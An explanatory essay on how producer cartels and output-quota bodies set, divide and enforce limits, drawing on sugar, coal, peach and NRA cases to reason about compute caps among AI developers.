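# Industry bodies that limit their members' output: how they work, why they fall, and what they suggest for compute caps among AI developers

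## What is a shared output limit, and why do competitors agree to one?

A shared output limit is a cap on the total that a group of competing producers may make, catch, sell or use in production. The producers usually divide this total into quotas, one for each of them. Someone has to set the total, assign the quotas and act when a member exceeds its quota. If the producers run or elect a committee, association or cooperative to do this, it can be called a self-governance body. Fishing crews and makers of vitamins and chemicals have formed such bodies.

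Economists would call most of these bodies cartels. *International Cartels* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2008) applies that word to any agreement between firms to restrict output or set prices, so a cartel need not limit output. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) found that the Sugar Institute, the trade association of American cane sugar refiners from 1928 to 1936, never fixed prices or set quotas. It banned secret discounts so that refiners could see when a rival cut its price, and that was enough to push prices up.

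### Two motives for one rule

The familiar reason to limit output is to raise the price. When a group sells less, buyers bid more for what is left, and up to a point the group earns more in total. But producers may also hold back to prevent a harm that falls on all of them and grows with their total output, and the standard example is an exhausted fishery. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described the underlying problem, which he called the tragedy of the commons, using a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the gain from it but shares the damage to the pasture with everyone who grazes there, so each herder adds animals until the pasture fails.

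One rule can serve both purposes. *Conservation Through Collusion* (Adler, 2004) examines American fishing unions and cooperatives that were taken to court from the 1930s on for setting prices or restricting output. One of them, a cooperative of California boat owners called Monterey Sardine Industries, set the price of its members' sardines, and the local canneries agreed to buy only from members. This raised the members' income and, as Adler points out, held down the catch. Adler concedes that most such associations cared more about income than about conserving fish, but thinks their motive should matter little if the fish survive.

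Critics are more suspicious of motives. *Antitrust and the commons* (Yandle, 1998) quotes Adam Smith's remark that when people of the same trade meet, "the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public", but argues that appearances can mislead. Oystermen who coordinate to protect an overfished bed may do something useful and still risk breaking antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain competition, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. However, producers who want a higher price also have reason to say they are protecting the oysters, and the rule they write will look much the same.

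### Four firms

A small example shows how similar the two cases are. Four identical firms make the same good at a cost of 20 per unit. The price is 100 minus total output, so each extra unit any firm sells lowers the price for all four. A firm's profit per unit is therefore 80 minus total output, and its total profit is that amount multiplied by its own output.

The four firms earn the most together when their total output is 40. If each takes a quota of 10, the price is 60 and each earns 400. If one firm breaks its quota while the other three stay at 10, it earns *q* × (50 − *q*) from an output of *q*, which is highest at *q* = 25. The price then drops to 45, and that firm earns 625 while the other three earn 250 each.

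If nobody holds back, each firm keeps adjusting its output until none can gain by changing it further. For firms like these, each then makes 80 divided by one more than the number of firms, which gives an output of 16 per firm here.

| Situation | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four keep to a quota of 10 | 40 | 60 | 400 |
| One firm makes 25, three make 10 | 55 | 45 | 625 for the one, 250 for each of the three |
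| All four compete freely, making 16 each | 64 | 36 | 256 |

So every member benefits from the limit, but each would earn more by being the only one to break it. A firm that keeps its quota while a rival cheats earns 250, slightly less than it would with no agreement, and it can do better by cheating too. If a second firm responds by raising its output to 17.5, it earns about 306, while the two firms still at their quotas earn 175 each. A promise alone doesn't change these incentives, but penalties or the prospect of dealing with the same rivals for years can.

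Economists call this the Cournot game, after Cournot, who introduced it with two firms in 1838. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* also calls the version with many firms the tragedy of the commons, which is Hardin's term.

Firms may also limit output to conserve a resource rather than to raise the price. Suppose the four firms are fishing boats that sell into a market so large that their catch does not affect the price, which stays at 100. The more fish they take together, the thinner the stock and the longer each boat must search, so a unit of fish costs 20 plus the total catch. Profit per unit is again 80 minus the total catch, so every profit figure in the table still applies. *Joint Production Games and Share Functions* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) places both cases in one family of games, in which each player's payoff depends only on that player's own choice and the sum of everyone's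 choices. A boat owner who sincerely wants to save the fish therefore faces the same temptation as a price-fixer, and needs the same quotas and policing.

The two limits affect everybody else differently. When the four firms limit output to raise the price, together they gain 576 compared with free competition. Their buyers lose 1,248, if a buyer's gain is what a unit is worth to the buyer minus the price paid. When the four boats limit their catch, they gain the same 576, but buyers still pay 100.

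Most real cases probably lie somewhere between the two. Mason and Phillips (1997), in *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Commons Through Cooperation*, consider a commons in which each firm's costs rise with the industry's output. They note that firms ease this problem by jointly restricting their harvest, but that prices then rise. To combine both effects in the example, suppose that each extra unit lowers the price by a half and raises everyone's unit cost by a half. Profits are the same as before, so the four firms would again choose a total of 40. But the total that is best for producers and buyers together is now about 53. Their combined gain is 2,000 at a total of 40, compared with 2,048 under free competition. The members' preferred limit therefore does slightly more harm than having no limit, even though each firm's output does raise the others' costs.

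The four firms choose 40 whether the shared hazard is all, half or none of the problem, so their choice is not evidence about the hazard. This gives critics a better argument than Smith's remark does. But more competition does not always solve the problem. *Too Many or Too Few?*, from the Rennes School of Business, summarises a 2023 model of firms that draw on one non-renewable resource, such as an oil reservoir. In the model, adding firms weakens their power over the price but worsens overuse, and under certain conditions an intermediate number of firms is best for society.

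The fishing example also assumes that the harm falls on the producers themselves. If much of it falls on people outside the industry, members have no commercial reason to take that part into account and may well set the limit too high.

### Three legal forms

A private agreement covers only the producers who join it, and in most countries today it is unlawful, so its members cannot ask a court to enforce their quotas. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, lists agreements to "establish output restrictions or quotas" among hard core cartels, its term for the worst breaches of competition law. In a survey reported by the OECD (2025), all 38 respondents (37 countries and the European Union) said such cartels were illegal even without proof of harm to the market.

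A body has government backing when a law or order makes its limits binding, including on producers who never agreed to them. The OECD's definition of a hard core cartel leaves out agreements that national law exempts or requires. An exemption lets willing producers agree without fear of prosecution, but it doesn't stop outsiders, meaning producers the limit does not bind, from expanding while members hold back. To stop them, the law has to impose the limit. Levenstein and Suslow also separate state-run cartels from private ones because a government may want much more from a cartel than profit.

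An agreement across borders joins producers or governments from more than one country, so no single legislature can bind everyone in it. It may be private or backed by governments. Levenstein and Suslow cite estimates that international cartels controlled 30 to 40 percent of world trade in the 1930s, when much of the world tolerated or encouraged them. Private agreements across borders can still be subject to national law. Since a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa in the 1940s, American courts have claimed jurisdiction over agreements made abroad if the parties meant to affect the American market and did affect it.

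### Who can end a body

Political durability is a body's ability to keep its authority when members, rivals, courts or governments turn against it. Six groups can bring a body down, even if its limit makes economic sense. For example, a lawsuit can end a body that serves its members well.

- Outsiders do it by growing. If a fifth firm joins the example while the four members stay at 10, its best output is 20. It earns 400, as much as each member did before, and cuts every member's profit to 200.
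- Disadvantaged members, who think their quota too small, can refuse to abide by the agreement until they get a larger one. Levenstein and Suslow tell how Archer Daniels Midland, an American company, entered the market for lysine, a feed additive, with a new technology and demanded a third of the cartel's worldwide sales. The established Japanese firms gave way only after a global price war.
- Rival associations represent some of the same producers. They can offer easier terms or lobby against the first body's right to speak for the trade.
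- Buyers and suppliers can deal with outsiders, or go to court. The fishing associations policed their limits through the canneries, because, as Adler explains, sales are easier to watch than boats; a cannery that bought from anyone would have undone the arrangement. Customers sued in September 2026, when, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, four chatbot subscribers accused AI developers of an unlawful agreement to slow down.
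- Courts can forbid the practices that a body exists to carry out. The US Department of Justice sued the Sugar Institute in 1931, and when the Supreme Court ruled against its main practices in 1936, the refilers' own choice, according to Genesove and Mullin, was to dissolve it.
- Governments can prosecute, and they can also withdraw a protection they once gave. Japan long regarded cartels as a useful cure for excessive competition, and its competition authority began to remove their exemptions in the early 1990s.

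### Compute and the compute cap

The question arose for AI because Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that developers should slow down together so that safety work could keep up. Commercial pressure discourages any one developer from slowing alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had described this problem as a possible race to the bottom. But opponents can characterise a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, as the law firm Holland & Knight warned in *AI Pacing Agreements*.

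Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. A compute cap limits how much of it a developer may use for a stated purpose, such as one training run or all capabilities research. Capabilities research is work that makes models more able, as distinct from serving customers or research with little effect on ability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, for example, model a cap of 15 percent on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Such a cap limits something firms use in production, whereas a catch limit restricts what they bring to market. The hazard also differs from the fishery's, because most of the people at risk are outside the industry. Amodei's fears include AI agents that take over much of the internet, and most of the people this would harm do not build AI. Developers who considered only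 their own losses would have a reason to hold back, though perhaps not far enough.

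## How does a committee set the total and divide it?

Quotas are worth money, and every way of dividing them favours some members over others. Members therefore also fight over who sits on the committee that assigns quotas and how it votes.

### Who sits on the committee

In most self-governance bodies, the members elect a committee from among themselves. British coal owners did this under schemes set up after a 1930 Act of Parliament. One scheme, printed in full in the London Gazette (1930), the government's official journal, had owners elect separate committees for standard tonnages, quotas and exports. A mine's standard tonnage was the base figure for its quota. On paper, the separate committees let owners argue about the relative size of their mines without reopening the year's total. Committee members left office every 30 June but could stand again.

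Growers of cling peaches in California, a variety that goes almost entirely to canneries, had less freedom. They worked under a marketing order, a legal instrument dating from the 1930s that lets farmers of one crop adopt rules binding on all of them. *Marketing Orders, Cartels, and Cling Peaches* (Jamison, 1966) describes a board of industry members that recommended controls, which a government agency had to approve. Many board members were also directors of the growers' cooperatives. One of these cooperatives, whose members grew 35 to 40 percent of the crop, bargained with the canners over the price. The people who advised on how much fruit to withhold were therefore often the people negotiating its price. Raisin growers, maple syrup producers and Texas oil companies have also had limits backed by law.

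### How votes are weighted

Suppose four producers, A, B, C and D, together made 100 units last year and want to cut the total to 80. They could divide the 80 in proportion to past output, in proportion to capacity (the most each could make with its present plant), or equally.

| Producer | Past output | Capacity | Quota by past output | Quota by capacity | Equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
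| A | 40 | 50 | 32 | 25 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 24 | 15 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 40 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A and B do best if quotas are based on past output. C and D do worst under that rule and would each get 20 under either of the others. D has the most at stake. A quota of 8 would leave four-fifths of its plant idle, while a quota of 20 would let it double its output in a year when the group is cutting back.

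If votes are weighted by output, the proposal to use past output wins by 70 to 30. If each producer has one vote, the result is a tie. In the British scheme the chairman had a casting vote as well as an ordinary one, so in a group like this the choice of chairman would decide the result. But according to the London Gazette, the scheme also let any representative reject a show of hands and demand a vote by standard tonnage. A or B would demand one and win, so equal voting held only when the large owners accepted the result.

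Another British scheme in the Gazette combined the two principles during its first year. Each owner had one vote, plus one more for every 10,000 tons of past output. An owner with 10,000 tons had two votes and an owner with 400,000 tons had 41, so the larger owner had produced forty times as much coal but had only about twenty times as many votes.

Allocating votes by output can also make a rule hard to change. Once the past-output rule is in force, A and B hold 56 of the 80 units of quota. That is still 70 percent, so they can keep the rule as long as they agree.

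Giving each member one vote has a different weakness, because some majority can always gain by replacing the proposed division with another. A and B need only one more vote, and they can get it by offering C a quota of 21 at D's expense. The resulting division of 31, 23, 21 and 5 passes by three to one. But D can then propose 10, 26, 24 and 20, which B, C and D all prefer. This instability is probably one reason members prefer to agree on a formula rather than vote on the numbers each time.

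Some laws require a majority of both producers and volume. According to Jamison, 51 percent of the affected producers could establish a Californian marketing order if they grew 65 percent of the volume. A and B would fail that test because they have the volume but are only half of the producers. They would pass the federal test, which accepted either two-thirds of the voters or the producers of two-thirds of the volume. But a group that wins the vote may be unable to run the scheme. Californian officials told Jamison in 1963 that opposition from as few as 20 percent of producers could frustrate an order and make enforcement too expensive.

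### Forecasting the total

A committee has to estimate what members would otherwise produce and what buyers would pay for different amounts before it can set a limit. The peach board estimated supply and demand every year. If it expected too much fruit, it could order a "green drop", in which growers stripped the unripe peaches from a set share of their trees. It could also have canners set aside a percentage of sound fruit on arrival and charge the cost to the growers.

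The green drop saves the expense of picking, but the board has to act on a forecast of the harvest. If it waits and has fruit diverted at the cannery, it knows more about the harvest, but growers have already paid to pick and haul the fruit. In 1962 they spent about $421,000 picking and hauling peaches that canners then diverted.

Demand is harder to judge. Selling less increases total revenue only if the price rises by a larger percentage than the quantity falls. The studies Jamison cites found that wholesale prices for canned cling peaches rose by a smaller percentage, so canners took in less money when they sold less. A committee that considers only the price per ton paid to growers could easily set the limit too low for the industry as a whole.

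From 1963 the growers' bargaining cooperative tried to avoid part of this problem by offering canners a schedule of prices. Under the schedule they accepted for 1965, canners would pay $69 a ton if they processed 680,000 tons or less, and the price fell in steps to $60 at 790,000 tons or more. Growers would get roughly $47 million for any tonnage in between, so they no longer had to guess the right total. But bad weather cut the crop below 680,000 tons, and growers earned less than planned.

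### Dividing the total, and the race to build

Cartels most often give each member a fixed percentage of its output in a chosen set of past years, called the base period. Members can check the figures, and nobody's relative position changes on the day the agreement starts. But the base period goes out of date. If D finished a large new plant just after it, for example, D's past output of 10 understates what it can now produce.

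A capacity rule deals with D's complaint, but it gives every member a reason to build plant that nobody needs. In the example, each unit of capacity earns half a unit of quota. If D adds 40 units of plant, total capacity rises to 200 and each unit earns only 0.4. D's quota goes up from 20 to 32, while A falls to 20, B to 12 and C to 16. The group's total output hasn't changed, so D's gain of 12 comes entirely from the other three. They can protect their quotas only by building as well. If all four producers double their original capacity, they end up with the quotas they started with and another 160 units of idle plant.

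The waste can be very large. Let *V* be the total profit from all the quotas, before the cost of plant, and let *K* be total capacity. A producer with capacity *k* gains extra profit of *V* × (*K* − *k*) / *K*² from one more unit of plant, so the unit is worth building as long as it costs less than that. If there are four identical producers, and plant is cheap enough for all of them to hold more than they can use, they stop building when their total spending on plant reaches three-quarters of *V*. The fraction is higher with more producers.

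The coal owners of the Ruhr, in western Germany, had a similar rule for ten years. *Fuel, Fear, and Fault* (Yajima, 2024) recounts that almost 100 mining companies founded the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate in 1893, after nearly two decades of looser agreements had proved too fragile. Members sold their coal to the syndicate, which resold it and so controlled almost 90 percent of Ruhr coal and about half of Germany's. The Allied occupation authorities liquidated the syndicate in September 1945, according to *Das Rheinisch-Westfälische Kohlen-Syndikat* (Kroker, 1980).

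Under the syndicate's first contract, an owner who sank a new shaft, or fitted out an existing one for production, could claim a larger quota. Bosenick (1906), in *Der Steinkohlenbergbau in Preussen und das Gesetz des abnehmenden Ertrages*, reports that owners sank many new shafts. In its annual report, the mining association doubted that mining needs justified all the recent ones, and suspected that some were insurance against output cuts, which an owner with a large quota on paper would feel less. The northern mines expanded in this way, while the small mines in the south hardly changed.

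Between 1893 and 1903 the members' combined quotas rose by 80 percent, from 35.4 to 63.8 million tonnes, but output rose by only 60 percent. In 1902 they mined about four-fifths of their combined quotas. Not all of this expansion was waste, because growing demand would have justified some of the new shafts in any case.

A new contract in 1903 ended what Bosenick calls the hunt for quota. It fixed each member's quota, so sinking a new shaft no longer raised it. From 1904 to the start of 1913, the combined quotas grew by less than 9 percent. But owners who had already built shafts to get a larger quota kept the increase. Bosenick notes that many mines could not have produced their full quota even if the syndicate had allowed it.

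Members may not have gained much overall. *Is Cartelisation Profitable?* used share prices and company accounts from 1893 to 1913 and found that the syndicate had no significant effect on its members' profitability, though it steadied the price of coal. Spending on surplus shafts might help explain the lack of effect on profitability. The syndicate may also have wanted stability more than profit, which is how Peters (1989) describes its aims in *Managing Competition in German Coal, 1893–1913*.

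Steelworks that owned mines burned some of their own coal instead of selling it, and the syndicate eventually gave this coal a separate quota. Under a later contract, due to run until 1942, one mining company had a quota of 11 million tonnes for sales and another of 304,100 tonnes for coal used within its own group, which it delivered directly to an ironworks. In 1912 the syndicate's members mined 93.8 million tonnes, but their quotas totalled only about 80 million. Coal that owners used themselves probably accounts for much of the difference.

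Exempting members' own use is easier to defend when the limit is meant to hold up the price, since coal that an owner burns does not compete for customers. Even then the exemption weakens the limit, because a steelworks with its own mine buys less from everybody else. The exemption makes little sense if the limit is meant to prevent a harm that grows with total output. If A in the example burned 15 units in its own furnaces, a limit of 80 on sales would permit an output of 95.

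### Whether members can trade quotas

If shares are fixed, members with high costs tend to produce units that others could make for less. Suppose a unit sells for 60 and costs B 50 to make, but costs D only 30. B earns 10 from each unit of quota and D could earn 30, so both gain if D buys quota from B at any price between 10 and 30. The total stays at 80 and the group spends less to produce it. Trading lets production move to the members with the lowest costs, while those who received quota in the original division can still profit by selling it. Members of a pollock fishing cooperative off Alaska trade shares for this reason.

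The Ruhr owners found other ways to do the same thing. After 1903 an owner with several shafts could shift output to the better ones without losing quota. Companies also merged and pooled their quotas. Peters counts these mergers and loopholes in the contract among the reasons the syndicate survived for two decades without government support, even though its members had very different costs.

In the British scheme that set up separate committees, owners could register tonnage in a common pool. The scheme's secretary paid out the proceeds every month in proportion to the tonnage sold for each owner, according to the Gazette. Any tonnage unsold at the end of the period lapsed, so owners could not save it for later.

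Critics usually object that trading quotas closes plants and leaves fewer producers. *Cartel Control* (Kronstein and Leighton, 1946), a hostile study of how European governments supervised cartels, describes a dispute in the German wire industry over a firm that had bought a competitor's entire quota before the cartel formed. The cartel's managers objected that such a transfer forced plants to close and served only to restrict production. An arbitration tribunal ruled against them, and in 1936 Germany's highest civil court upheld the ruling on the grounds that cartels and quotas generally restricted production.

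When members' votes are proportional to their quotas, a member that buys quota also gains votes. If A bought 9 units from B under the past-output rule, it would hold 41 of the 80 votes and could decide everything alone.

### What newcomers receive

Suppose E, with a capacity of 40 and no past output, joins the four original producers. E gets nothing under the past-output rule. Under the other two rules it gets 16, which the existing members have to give up between them. A newcomer that gets nothing may stay out of the trade, produce as an outsider, or fight for a share, as Archer Daniels Midland did in lysine.

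Existing members can resent a generous policy just as much. Kronstein and Leighton mention a German firm that tried to leave its cartel in 1935 after a reallocation of quotas to non-members had shifted the balance of power. The Cartel Court refused to let it leave, partly because the firm had not exhausted the remedies in the cartel's own rules.

The Californian peach order took the most open approach. It applied to new growers as well as existing ones, but it did not limit planting. In a green drop, each grower gave up the same percentage of the crop, so the order in effect divided the total by capacity, and a grower with more trees had more fruit left to sell.

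According to Jamison's figures, the acreage of cling peaches rose by almost 34 percent between 1950 and 1964, and the crop by 71 percent. Production of the other main canning fruits (Bartlett pears, apricots and freestone peaches) rose by 22 percent over the same period, while their acreage fell slightly. Growth of about 18 percent is enough to offset a 15 percent cut, and the cling peach crop grew by far more. In 1950 the order removed 95,000 tons and growers sold 412,000 tons for canning. In 1964 it removed 143,000 tons and they sold 789,000.

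Growers had two reasons to plant. High-yield orchards produced peaches for about $24 a ton less than low-yield ones, so a price that kept low-yield growers in business was very attractive to high-yield growers. The order also seemed to remove much of the crop's risk. From 1955 to 1964, growers' total revenue fell by an average of only 8 percent in bad years and rose by about 22 percent in good ones.

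Jamison estimates that the average grower's returns were below full costs in every year from 1958 to 1964. In 1962 alone, growers spent about $4.9 million on fruit they never sold, which came from about 12 percent of the bearing acreage.

Jamison admits that nobody can know what growers would have planted without the order. The other fruits had markets of their own, and the order paid for advertising that may have increased demand for peaches. Still, the timing fits, since planting generally rose and fell with the previous year's returns, and the rapid growth after 1956 came right after two very profitable years.

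The board's one tool for reducing capacity was to let growers count trees they pulled out towards the next season's green drop. Between 1959 and 1964 these credits met about a third of the requirement. But large growers pulled and replanted some trees almost every year, so they could often claim credit for removals they would have made anyway. They also replaced old trees with young ones that would soon bear more fruit. By the early 1960s some in the industry were discussing limits on production and entry, which were the only kind of control missing from the order.

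### How often to reopen the shares

Members who feel trapped by an old base period will ask for a newer one. Updating it every year may seem fair, but it lets a member earn a larger quota by cheating unless the committee excludes output above quota from the calculation. If everyone keeps to the past-output quotas in the example, updating changes nothing, because outputs of 32, 24, 16 and 8 are in the same proportions as before. But if D makes 16 instead of 8 and the committee uses that year as the new base, D's quota rises to about 14.5 and everyone else's falls.

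Long contracts avoid this, but they postpone the conflict until renewal. The syndicate's 1903 contract ran to the end of 1915 and would then continue for ten years unless members gave notice. As expiry approaches, the members who could best survive open competition gain bargaining power, because they would lose least if the agreement lapsed. Kronstein and Leighton report that in 1931 the German coal industry asked the government to release it from its cartel obligations, so that backward companies would have to meet its demands or go out of business. According to newspaper reports they cite, the coal syndicate also threatened to block its own extension unless wages were cut. The small mines urged the government to give way on wages, because they needed the syndicate to protect them from a sudden fall in prices.

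## What makes members comply?

Once a committee has assigned quotas, each member decides every season whether to keep to its own. To influence that decision, the committee needs reports of what members produced and some way to check those reports. It then has to judge whether a discrepancy was a breach or an honest mistake, choose a punishment, and decide when to forgive.

### How large a penalty has to be

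In the four-firm example, cheating raises a firm's profit for one season from 400 to 625, a gain of 225. Suppose the committee catches half of all breaches and fines the offender. A firm that cares only about its average profit expects to pay half the fine, so the fine has to exceed 450 to deter it. If the committee catches only one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed 2,250, which is more than five seasons' profit. Many firms couldn't pay that much, so at some point the committee has to catch more breaches instead of raising the fine.

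A private cartel usually cannot collect fines through the courts, but its members can threaten to stop holding back. If the other three firms respond to cheating by competing freely from the next season on, each firm earns 256 a season instead of 400. The cheat gains 225 once and then loses 144 every season. Let *δ* be what a unit of next season's profit is worth to the firm today, so that a unit two seasons away is worth *δ*². The firm complies if

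144 × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) ≥ 225.

The sum in brackets equals *δ* / (1 − *δ*), so *δ* has to be at least 225/369, or about 0.61.

Doubts about the agreement's future can push *δ* that low, though interest rates alone rarely do. A firm that sees a 40 percent chance each season that a court will dissolve the agreement has a *δ* of at most 0.6, so it will cheat. Slow detection also weakens the threat. If the others take two seasons to notice, a cheating firm collects 225 twice before it loses anything, and the threshold rises to 0.78. With ten firms selling into the same market, the threshold would be 0.75 even with prompt detection, because each firm has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose.

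Permanent competition also hurts the three firms that kept to their quotas. After one firm cheats, all four would gain by going back to their quotas, so a firm may doubt that the others will carry out the threat. A shorter punishment is easier to believe. If *δ* is 0.9, one season of open competition costs the cheat only about 130, but two seasons cost it about 246, which is enough to deter it. The group can then return to its quotas.

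### Confidential figures at the Sugar Institute

The Sugar Institute secured considerable compliance with very weak punishments. It policed refiners' pricing practices and did not set quotas. One member proposed giving each refiner a percentage of total output, based on its wartime capacity plus half of any later increase, but the others never acted on this. A breach was therefore a secret discount, or a practice that could hide one. For example, a broker who also owned a warehouse could favour a customer by waiving the storage charge.

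According to Genesove and Mullin, refiners sent the Institute weekly figures for production, deliveries and stocks. The staff filed each report under a code letter instead of the refiner's name and usually circulated only the totals. A refiner could compare the totals with its own figures. If its share had fallen for no obvious reason, a rival was probably undercutting it.

Sales figures would have exposed a discount sooner, but the largest refiner, American Sugar, refused to supply them. It had about a quarter of the market, so its rivals would have learned much more from its figures than it would have learned from theirs. Three other refiners then stopped reporting sales. The Institute responded by sending sales statistics only to refiners that contributed, which worked for a time. But each refiner that dropped out made the totals less useful and more revealing about those that remained.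 By May 1930 only four southern refiners were still reporting sales, and the Institute gave up.

Genesove and Mullin found no sign that the Institute ever audited the production, delivery or sales reports, but they found only one apparent case of deliberate misreporting, which concerned undelivered orders. They suggest that a false report was hard to sustain because rivals could hear from brokers and customers, and could see how much raw sugar a refiner bought.

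The Institute audited the sugar that refiners stored in distant markets, and it investigated brokers and warehouses. It had trouble finding suitable investigators, because the refiners' employees knew the trade but worked for interested parties. When an Institute employee reported that a grocery company supplied by the refiner Godchaux had links to warehouses, Godchaux called him biased and barred him from its offices. The Institute turned to outside firms, but the accountants it hired to audit stocks admitted that they had no experience with that kind of audit. Members could also withdraw their consent, and Godchaux refused one audit because a competitor, Colonial, had not submitted to the same checks.

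From May 1929 an Enforcement Committee ruled on disputed cases. Refiners were supposed to make customers collect their sugar within 30 days, and to report any orders that still lacked delivery instructions. In January 1930 the committee took up misreporting by the refiners American Sugar and Spreckels. Both admitted that they had accepted dummy instructions from the grocery chain A&P, which A&P meant to cancel later, and had left those orders out of their reports. National, the second-largest refiner, said it would stop reporting such figures, apparently the only punishment the two received. It agreed to resume a week later, on the understanding that everyone would report honestly.

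*Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) found similar restraint elsewhere in the Institute's record. When members cheated, the others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of their contracts with selling agents. Members also used meetings to settle whether someone had cheated and to explain moves that rivals might have mistaken for cheating. The retaliation was much milder than the permanent return to competition assumed in the arithmetic above, yet within a year the Institute had doubled the refiners' margin of price over marginal cost, as a share of price.

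Much of the evidence about the Institute's inner workings comes from notes that Louis Place, a vice president of one refiner, wrote between January 1929 and July 1930. He wrote them for about six colleagues, so they are probably candid, but he had strong opinions about how the Institute should operate.

The refiners evidently wanted more power than the Institute had given them. In August 1933 they proposed a code, under a new farm law, that would have let their board audit any member without asking first. A violator could have owed damages or lost its government licence. The Secretary of Agriculture rejected the code because it did too little for consumers, but by then other industries' rules were gaining the force of law.

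### Machine hours in the cotton mills

Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, industries wrote "codes of fair competition", which became law when President Franklin Roosevelt approved them. The Act's supporters blamed the Depression on cut-throat competition. Industries could restrict competition among themselves but had to raise wages in return (Taylor and Klein, *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, 2008). A new agency, the National Recovery Administration, oversaw 765 main and supplementary codes.

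The first code covered cotton textiles. The directors of the industry's trade association, the Cotton-Textile Institute, wanted a 40-hour working week and an 80-hour weekly limit on running the mills. According to Time's *One Month; One Code* (1933), the association's head at first had support from the owners of only 10 million of the industry's 30 million spindles. Support had grown to 77 percent of the industry when Roosevelt signed the code on 9 July, and the rest had until 17 July to agree or be forced in. Roosevelt had approved the code for only four months, but a week later *Executive Order 6206-A* (1933) removed the four-month limit at the industry's request.

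An industry committee administered the limit on machine hours. Like a compute cap, such a limit restricts an input, and it has some of the same strengths and weaknesses. An inspector can more easily see whether a mill is running at midnight than count the cloth it sells. But the limit doesn't restrict hourly output, so an owner can still produce more by installing faster machines. It also affects mills unequally. Under an 80-hour limit, a mill that had run 120 hours a week would have to cut back by a third, while one that had run 55 hours could expand by 45 percent. Mills that ran through the night had the most to lose, which may explain some of the early reluctance.

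Owners soon asked for exemptions. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6242-C* (1933) records that the bankrupt Alabama Mills applied for one in the code's first month. Makers of yarn and fabric for tyres won a temporary reprieve while officials heard their case, but Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6476* (1933) ended the reprieve in December.

The single limit also became more complicated. *Codes of Fair Competition*, the official collection of codes and orders, lists further limits on machine hours in December 1933, and a later volume lists separate ones for carded yarn, wide bed sheeting and fine goods. Separate limits can follow demand more closely, but they give a mill that makes several products a reason to book its hours under the product with the loosest limit. A compute cap that applied only to capabilities research would give developers a similar reason to classify that research as something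 else.

### The compliance crisis of 1934

On paper, the Recovery Administration's codes had the strong penalties that the Sugar Institute lacked. A violator faced a fine of up to $500, six months in prison or both, and each day counted as a new offence. A $500 fine equalled 1,250 hours' pay at the suggested minimum wage of 40 cents an hour.

The government expected more from the Blue Eagle, an emblem that firms could display only while they complied. Roosevelt asked shoppers to buy from firms that displayed it, and compliant firms were supposed to buy only from each other. The emblem had some effect at first. When Henry Ford refused to sign the car industry's code, newspapers vilified him and several states stopped buying Ford cars.

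Enforcement usually began with a written complaint. A field officer investigated and tried to persuade the firm to comply, and if that failed, the local director invited the owner in. Only the national director in Washington could impose a formal sanction, after a closed hearing. Even then, the firm could first sign a promise to comply. If it still broke the code, it received a telegram ordering it to hand its Blue Eagle to the local postmaster. The Recovery Administration had to refer a case elsewhere to seek a fine or a prison sentence.

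Few complaints reached the courts. Taylor and Klein report that the field offices processed 155,102 complaints by May 1935 and settled 88,872 valid ones through persuasion and threats. They sent 7,136 cases to Washington, which passed 2,064 to its lawyers, and 564 reached the courts, or about one for every 275 complaints. If only one breach in 275 led to a fine, the fine in the four-firm example would have to exceed 61,875, or about 155 seasons' profit, to deter a breach. This comparison is rough. The chance of a penalty may have been higher, because many complaints were unfounded and some violators had to pay back wages without going to court, or lower, because many breaches must have gone unreported.

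Taylor and Klein wanted to explain why firms complied at first and then stopped in the spring of 1934, although the penalties had not changed. In their model, a firm complies if

Members comply when their expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the gain from cheating plus the cost of obeying the code. The expected loss is the chance of losing the emblem multiplied by the business lost as a result, plus the chance of a fine multiplied by the size of the fine.

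A firm weighs the chances of punishment as it perceives them. Suppose one of the four firms would gain 225 by cheating and save another 25 by paying lower wages, for a total of 250. It thinks it has a one in two chance of losing its emblem, which would cost it 400, and a one in ten chance of a fine of 600. Its expected loss is 200 plus 60, or 260, so it complies. If it sees other violators escape punishment and halves both estimates, its expected loss falls to 130 and it cheats.

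The firms that think punishment least likely cheat first. When nothing happens to them, others come to think punishment less likely and follow. David Mason, who ran the lumber code, described much the same sequence in his industry. Firms complied for months because they feared punishment, until a few violators went unpunished, became "more brazen and outspoken", and encouraged their neighbours. In Lincoln, Nebraska, the local compliance board resigned in December 1933 because Washington had not acted on its cases. It estimated that only 30 percent of the city's firms were complying, though almost all displayed the Blue Eagle.

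To test the idea, Taylor and Klein counted how many of the first 25 advertisements showed the emblem in each Thursday's issue of eight newspapers. The share peaked at 44 percent in the autumn of 1933, halved by January 1934 and was around 5 percent in 1935. They compared it with monthly output in 66 industries and hourly pay in 30, from 1927 to 1937, allowing for changes in the money supply and government spending, among other things. Output grew more slowly and pay rose faster when more advertisements carried the emblem. Their estimates imply that, compared with having no Act, monthly output growth in an industry under a code was about 4 percentage points lower when 44 percent of advertisements carried the emblem, and slightly higher when 5 percent did. Complaints about breaches of trade rules also tended to rise as the emblem's share fell, with a correlation of −0.61 between the two.

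The timing fits their explanation, but the test is not very strong. The emblem measure is the same for every industry in a given month, so anything else that faded across the country at the same time could produce a similar pattern. Taylor and Klein also acknowledge that firms may have dropped the emblem because the codes were already collapsing. The accounts from lumber and Lincoln are better evidence that firms learned from seeing violators go unpunished.

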